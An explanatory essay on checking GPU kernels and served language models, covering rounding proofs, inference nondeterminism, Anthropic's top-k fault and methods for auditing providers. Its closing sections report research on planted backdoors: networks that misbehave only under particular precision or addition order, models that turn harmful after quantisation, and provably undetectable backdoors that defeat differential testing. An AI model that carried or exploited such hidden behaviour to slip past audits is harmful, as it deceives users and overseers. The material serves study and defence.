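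Mirage avoids rounding by calculating with remainders. It takes two prime numbers p and q such that q divides p − 1, and works modulo q inside exponents and modulo p elsewhere. It replaces e with a number ω whose q-th power is 1 modulo p. With p = 7 and q = 3, ω can be 2, because 2³ = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. Exponentials can still be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 2¹ × 2² = 8, which is 1 modulo 7, and the exponents add to 3, which is 0 modulo 3, so the sum gives 2⁰ = 1 as well.

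Exponentials make each test much weaker than it is for polynomials. If the difference of the two programs has k terms, a wrong candidate can pass one test with a probability of up to about 1 − 1/k. With 64 terms, Mirage needs about 900 tests to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong candidate to one in a million. Driscoll and colleagues object that the method is not provably sound over the real numbers. For instance, a nonzero difference of 7x becomes zero modulo 7, though a large prime makes such an accident unlikely.

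The test also applies to the graph of operators, not to the finished kernel. Mirage chooses the memory layout, the order of operations and the synchronisation points after the test, because these should not affect correctness. However, wrong addresses and missing barriers are common faults in real kernels.

### What equality over the reals leaves open

A proof over the real numbers ignores rounding and overflow. Volta treats a conversion from fp32 to bf16 as doing nothing, so it would accept a kernel that adds a thousand ones in bf16 and returns 256. The two softmax formulas are equal over the real numbers, but for an input of 100 the textbook version computes exp(100), about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is far beyond the largest fp32 number. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while the other version returns the right answer.

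The proofs from RACER, Volta and DIRIGO also cover only the shapes and configurations that were checked. Chatterjee and colleagues describe an AI-written sigmoid kernel that handles four elements per thread and has a race only when the length is not a multiple of 4, so a proof for 1,024 elements does not cover 1,023. Arora and colleagues show that even the number of dimensions matters. One compiler rule treats two ways of shrinking a tensor as equivalent once every entry whose indices are all at least 1 is set to 0. The first way keeps the first half of each dimension, and the second keeps every other element. For a list of four numbers, both leave only the first number. For a 4 × 4 matrix, the first row and column of the result also survive, and the two methods fill them with different entries of the original, so the rule is false.

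For each rule, TensorRight calculates a number of dimensions beyond which no new cases arise, then proves every case up to that number with the sizes left as variables. RACER's proofs each cover a single shape and could benefit from a similar argument. For now, a tester has to check the shapes the library will handle, including those just above and below a block boundary.

NVIDIA's own tools translate each kernel from PTX into machine code for a particular GPU, and all of these checkers would miss a fault in that translation. PTX checkers also can't check libraries that vendors ship only as machine code, which include much of the most heavily used matrix code, such as cuBLAS.

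The hardware can differ from the model in either direction. Driscoll and colleagues found an AI-written kernel in which 64 threads read a 48-element array in a block's shared memory. On three generations of GPU the extra reads returned 0 and were harmless, but NVIDIA does not promise this for future chips, and Volta rejects the kernel. Volta also rejects three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial, which rely on groups of threads running in step. NVIDIA has since withdrawn that behaviour, so a kernel could pass a test on an old GPU and fail it on a new one.

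### Adding a proof about rounding

Of these gaps, rounding is the one that separates a proof of equality from a proof of bounded error. The error of a kernel has two parts:

computed result − specification = (computed result − kernel's exact formula) + (kernel's exact formula − specification)

An equivalence proof shows that the second bracket is 0. The first contains only rounding error, which numerical analysts have bounded on paper for decades. Long error analyses are easy to get wrong, but proof assistants can now check them line by line.

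LAProof, a library by Ariel Kellison, Andrew Appel and colleagues (2023), contains Coq-checked proofs of this kind for basic linear algebra operations. They cover dot products with and without fused multiply-adds, matrix–vector products and matrix–matrix products. The theorems hold for any length, account for the loss of precision in very small numbers, and rest on a formal model of IEEE 754 arithmetic. The library also links a theorem to real code, with a proof that a C function for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector is correct and accurate.

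VCFloat, which Appel and Kellison extended in 2024, handles the steps around the sums. The user supplies a formula with a fixed number of operations and a range for each input, and VCFloat produces a bound on the rounding error and a proof that Coq can check. It accepts stated error limits for library functions such as the exponential. For RMSNorm, a LAProof-style theorem could bound the error in the sum of squares, and VCFloat could carry that bound through the division and the reciprocal square root. The result would hold only for the stated input range, so a range well away from ε would exclude the rows where Shi found the largest rounding errors.

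Neither library can handle a GPU kernel on its own, because both were built around C programs and a kernel divides its sums among threads. The symbolic checkers could connect the libraries to kernels, since Volta already records each formula in the order in which the threads add the terms. It would also have to record the number formats, which it now discards. Tensor cores are harder to handle because they do not follow IEEE 754. The theorems would need a new model of the arithmetic, such as the formal description by Valpey, Li and colleagues, which is based on measurements.

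Driscoll and colleagues doubt that worst-case bounds are worth the effort, because reordered sums can have huge errors on contrived inputs. The objection is strong where large terms cancel, or where the kernel adds in a low-precision format such as bf16, for which the classical bound fails at 256 terms or more. For 4,096 products added in fp32, however, the bound is 0.024 per cent of the gauge, which is tight enough to be useful in a certificate.

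## From correct kernels to a served model

An error bound covers a single kernel, but a language model with 60 layers runs several hundred kernels for each token it generates. Whether the kernels' certificates combine into one for the whole model depends on which of the three claims they establish.

If every kernel is bit-exact and the rest of the program is the same, the whole model matches its reference bit for bit. Agreement on sampled inputs does not carry over to the model, because each kernel gets its inputs from earlier kernels, and those inputs may be very different from the test inputs. Bounded error carries over only in part, because each layer receives the errors of earlier layers and can magnify them.

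### How errors pass through a model

Let b be the largest error that the kernels in one layer can add, and let L be the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a small change in its input. The error bound after layer k is then

E(k) = L·E(k − 1) + b

If L is 1, the bound after 60 layers is 60b. If L is 1.1, it is about 3,000b, and if L is 2, it is about 10¹⁸b, which is too large to be useful. L is hard to determine for attention, because attention multiplies its inputs by each other, so the magnification depends on how large they are. As with a single kernel, the real error is usually far below the bound.

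The last layer produces the logits, from which the program picks the next token. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), it always picks the token with the highest logit. If that logit leads the next one by more than twice the error bound, no error within the bound can change the choice. When the lead is smaller, the choice can flip. In bf16, for example, logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both round to 20, and the program must break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as position in the vocabulary.

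A flipped token affects everything after it, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI services, gives this as the reason a tester cannot simply compare two texts word by word. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of flipping, about 63 per cent of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one flip.

Ordinary changes to a server can cause flips. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, answers can change significantly with the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the line of reasoning and affect the accuracy of the final answer.

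### Why one prompt gets many answers

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested the usual explanation for nondeterminism, that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time. Horace He and colleagues found that this hardly matters when a model is only generating text. They multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results every time.

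The batch size matters much more. A server processes many users' requests together, and a kernel may split its sums differently for large and small batches. A user cannot see how busy the server is, so the answer appears to change at random.

He and colleagues show the effect with a single fp32 matrix product. They multiplied one row by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The correct entries are at most about 1.7 million, so the difference is at least 0.1 per cent, and PyTorch's default tolerance would reject it. But large terms cancel in these sums, and the gauge of each entry is about two billion. The difference is less than a millionth of the gauge, and the classical bound allows 0.024 per cent, so both results are correct by that standard.

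To test a whole model, the team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so a difference between two texts is weak evidence of a faulty kernel.

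The team then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size:

- For RMSNorm, one GPU core always adds up a whole row, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle.
- For matrix products, a single kernel configuration handles every shape. This costs about 20 per cent of the speed of cuBLAS.
- For attention, which sums over all earlier tokens, the server first writes the new tokens into its cache of stored ones. A kernel that handled 80 stored and 48 new tokens separately, in blocks of 32, would need five blocks, whereas 128 new tokens need only four.
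- The attention kernel also cuts long sums into pieces of a fixed size. It divides 1,000 terms into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, where an ordinary kernel might choose four pieces of 250 because four cores happen to be free.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The slowdown was moderate. On one GPU, a server running the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds for 1,000 requests with its normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the team improved the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on this work.

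Small numerical differences can also disturb training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it generates, and the training program normally uses different kernels from the server that generates the text. In an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed in every bit, and also when the team kept the mismatch but applied a standard statistical correction.

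A deterministic kernel can still be wrong, as the Ozaki II tests showed, but determinism makes exact comparison possible. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that if the model, software and GPU are all fixed, a checker can rerun the model and require identical logits. This check establishes bit-exactness for that one request, relative to a trusted copy of the same program, and stops working when the provider uses another type of GPU.

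### The top-k fault at Anthropic

A faulty kernel reached users of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. That September, the company explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* why some answers had been poor since August. Two of the causes were not kernel faults. A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts, which affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

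The third cause was a kernel for top-k, the operation that finds the k largest numbers in a list. A server uses it to discard improbable tokens before it draws one at random. When Anthropic runs a large model on TPUs, Google's AI chips, it spreads the model over tens of them, which makes exact sorting slow. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k, which is faster but may make mistakes among the least probable tokens.

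The fault goes back at least to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. Its engineers later traced the problem to mixed precision. The models computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some of the operations to fp32 for speed, so two steps could pick different tokens as the most probable.

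For example, suppose the highest probability is 0.3345, which bf16 stores as about 0.3340. If one step sets a cut-off at the fp32 value and another compares the bf16 value with it, the most probable token falls below the cut-off and is dropped. Each step is accurate for its own format, so both would pass a tolerance test. The fault comes from using them together, and it arose because the compiler made part of the calculation more precise.

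In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code and removed the workaround, which seemed no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The results could also depend on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on a CPU.

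A test of this kernel alone might well have passed, because the fault depended on the surrounding program. The scoring rule can also hide a serious error. If a tester scores an approximate top-k by the share of the true top k that it returns, a kernel that returns 49 of the 50 most probable tokens scores 98 per cent even if the missing one is the most probable.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance figures also missed the problem, as did its spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The company concluded that these evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token did not always spoil the final answer. Each of the three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

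Anthropic confirmed that the top-k fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It withdrew the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to an exact top-k, which turned out to have a much smaller speed penalty than before, and moved some related operations to fp32. It developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service.

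### Comparing scores

MLPerf Inference, a speed benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, requires a check on the whole model. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, companies in the "closed" division may rewrite the reference implementation but have to use the same model and reach a quality target. NVIDIA's list of targets for version 6.1 requires a system running DeepSeek-R1 to reach 99 per cent of the score of an fp16 reference, which answers 81.9 per cent of the questions correctly. A system running the older Llama 2 70B has to reach 99.9 per cent of the score of an fp32 reference and write answers more than 90 per cent as long as the reference's.

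The DeepSeek-R1 target allows a loss of one per cent of the reference score, which is 0.8 percentage points, or about 36 of the 4,388 questions. A kernel fault that spoiled one answer in 200 would lower the score by about 0.4 points and could go unnoticed. A stricter target could fail a correct implementation by chance, because the score of a model that samples its tokens at random can vary by up to about 0.6 points from one run to the next.

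Another gap can arise when a benchmark measures speed and accuracy on different data. For the model gpt-oss-120B, MLCommons (2026) times systems on short summaries of medical articles but measures their accuracy on hard mathematics, science and programming problems. A system could therefore use settings that favour speed in one run and accuracy in the other. MLCommons added two tests to guard against this. One repeats the science questions with the settings from the speed run. The other requires the average answer length in the speed run to be within 10 per cent of the reference, because a system that stops early finishes sooner.

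The Chinese company Moonshot AI has a similar problem with outside providers. It publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies sell access to them. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* reports that the quality of Kimi K2 varied between these companies and that customers had no easy way to check it. Karvonen and colleagues cite results from the first version of Moonshot AI's test of providers, in which some providers' tool calls (the model's requests to run outside programs) were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference's.

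Moonshot AI released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, in April 2026 alongside Kimi K2.6, and describes it in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It has six parts:

1. The service has to enforce the correct sampling settings, such as the temperature, before any other test begins.
2. A five-minute test on text in images checks that image input works at all.
3. A harder set of visual questions checks how the service prepares images.
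4. Competition mathematics with very long answers exposes faults in the cache and losses from quantisation that short answers hide.
5. A tool-calling test checks whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format.
6. A programming test has the model work as an agent on real software.

The whole run takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot AI publishes its own scores for comparison, such as 98.4 per cent in mathematics. Moonshot AI's investigation found that many of the poor results users reported came from wrong sampling settings. In *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, vLLM advises users who have trouble with Kimi K2's tool calls to get a newer chat template, which turns a conversation into the model's input text. Kernel tests would not detect wrong sampling settings or an outdated chat template.

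MLPerf and Moonshot AI's test both support a weaker claim than any of the three claims about kernels. They compare average scores on a sample of prompts, and an average can stay similar even when many answers change, as can happen with quantised models. A low score also does not show whether the kernels, the settings or the template caused it.

### Checking the text that a provider returns

A customer who can see only a provider's text can test whether it has the same statistical distribution as text from the reference model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, describes a method for this called model equality testing. The customer collects about ten answers per prompt from both the provider and a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets with a statistical test. The test's median power (the probability of detecting a change) was 77.4 per cent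 across a range of altered models. The method needs the model's weights, so for a closed model a customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones.

Honest providers also differ from each other. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which studies companies that pass requests on to other providers, warns that a hidden system prompt or a different sampling setting can change the answers enough that they seem to come from another model.

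*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such differences. It measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model, compared with a typical answer from that model. A change in settings usually shifts all the answers together, so the program first adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch looks normal. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. The limit on this count comes from running the same procedure on the real model with 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

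*API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 services that the researchers considered honest. When a provider secretly answered a tenth of 200 requests with another model, *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Model equality testing, calibrated on the same range of legitimate settings, detected no such provider in the cases the team tried. However, *API-TAIL* never detected substitution at a rate of one in ten when the substitute was an older Qwen model from its developer's own platform and the requests used default settings.

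These methods test whether the provider is serving a different model, which would change the text much more than most kernel faults do. Some of the settings that *API-TAIL* treats as legitimate use other number formats. A pass therefore suggests that the provider is running roughly the right model, but it certifies nothing about the kernels.

Karvonen and colleagues get much closer to the kernels by removing the randomness from sampling. Many servers, including vLLM, pick a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise. Their method, Token-DiFR, then works as follows:

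1. The provider returns its text, and the checker feeds the whole text into a trusted copy of the model.
2. At each position the checker computes the logits, adds the shared noise and finds the token with the highest total.
3. If the provider chose the same token, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the two totals.
4. The checker averages the scores and compares the result with scores from honest runs on other GPUs and with other kernels.

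The checker follows the provider's text, so the comparison can continue after a single flip. Suppose the checker's totals for "Queens" and "New" are 24.10 and 24.07. A provider that chose "New" gets a score of 0.03, and the checker continues from "New". A broken sampler would often choose tokens whose totals are much further below the highest.

More than 98 per cent of tokens usually match exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect 8-bit storage of the cache. It was also tested on a simulated fault resembling Anthropic's, in which the sampler chose 1 per cent of tokens uniformly at random from the top 2 or the top 32. It detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not separate the top-2 version from normal differences between GPUs, but a rule that gives more weight to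 rare large gaps could.

The limit in step 4 is a tolerance learned from correct runs, so it depends on which runs the checker accepts as correct. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face implementation differed from vLLM by about as much as 8-bit storage of the cache did. The team excluded it and concluded that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable. Token-DiFR therefore supports the weakest of the three claims, agreement within a tolerance on the tokens tested. But those tokens can come from real requests, including ones that no kernel tester would have thought of.

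A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. The provider sends a compressed copy of the model's activations, and the checker compares it with its own. This tests the calculation up to the logits but not the choice of token, so it would have missed Anthropic's top-k fault. A provider could write any text it liked and still pass by computing the correct activations for that text.

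Cryptography can replace the learned limit with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a provider show, without revealing the weights, that it carried out a stated computation. The proof establishes that one run was exact in whatever arithmetic it encodes. For now, this is too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters, or more than 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

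### Why a proof about a network may not cover the program

Some programs prove properties of a whole neural network, for example that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one. Like the equivalence checkers for kernels, they treat the network as a function over the real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that such a proof may not hold for the program that runs the network.

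Researchers planted behaviour that depends on how the machine does its arithmetic in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version was sensitive to the order of addition. In PyTorch on a GPU, it classified 0.11 per cent correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten. This can happen without a faulty kernel, since rounding in either order can stay within the classical bound. The network magnifies a permitted difference into a different answer, which is the extreme case of a large L.

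Szász and colleagues tested eight proof programs in ten set-ups. All ten detected the easiest of the planted networks but missed the one triggered by precision and the hardest of those triggered by order of addition. That hardest network was not triggered in any of the eight environments where the team ran it. They still count missing it as a failure, because some legitimate order of addition would trigger it and a proof should cover every order that can occur.

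Szász and colleagues propose proving the property for the arithmetic the deployed program actually performs. If the program always adds in the same order, and the proof follows that order with the same formats and rounding, one standard proof method becomes valid for the deployed network. Batch-invariant kernels could supply the fixed order on a given type of GPU, though nobody has proved such properties for anything close to the size of a language model. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding errors have simple bounds. They suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable when the order is unknown or varies.

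### Behaviour that someone has planted

These networks were built to expose a weakness in proofs, but a hostile supplier could exploit the same weakness. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can behave well in its published form and badly after a user quantises it with common tools. A supplier could exploit compilation in a similar way because it changes the order and precision of the calculation. In both cases every kernel can be correct, since the planted behaviour is in the weights.

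Kernel tests therefore do not help here. Developers have to repeat their safety tests after compiling a model, just as they do after quantising it. A cryptographic hash can show that a provider has not replaced the weights, but not that the original weights were harmless.

Differential testing of a served model can fail even with a perfect reference. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a model's maker can plant behaviour in it so that a tester with realistic computing power, able to query both the model and a clean copy, cannot find any input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It covers only testers who see just the outputs, and someone who can read the model's structure might still notice the addition. Their second construction hides the behaviour even from a tester who has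 the weights and the training data, but it applies only to a few simple kinds of model and needs a stronger cryptographic assumption.

The accuracy grades for matrix multiplication assume an honest provider, so they do not cover such cases. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for some tasks, a user can neutralise planted behaviour without finding it. The user asks the model about several randomised versions of an input and combines the answers, so the result does not depend on the exact input that an attacker prepared. The guarantee requires the correct answers to follow a simple rule, such as a function close to linear or polynomial, and nobody knows such a rule for the text that a language model should write.
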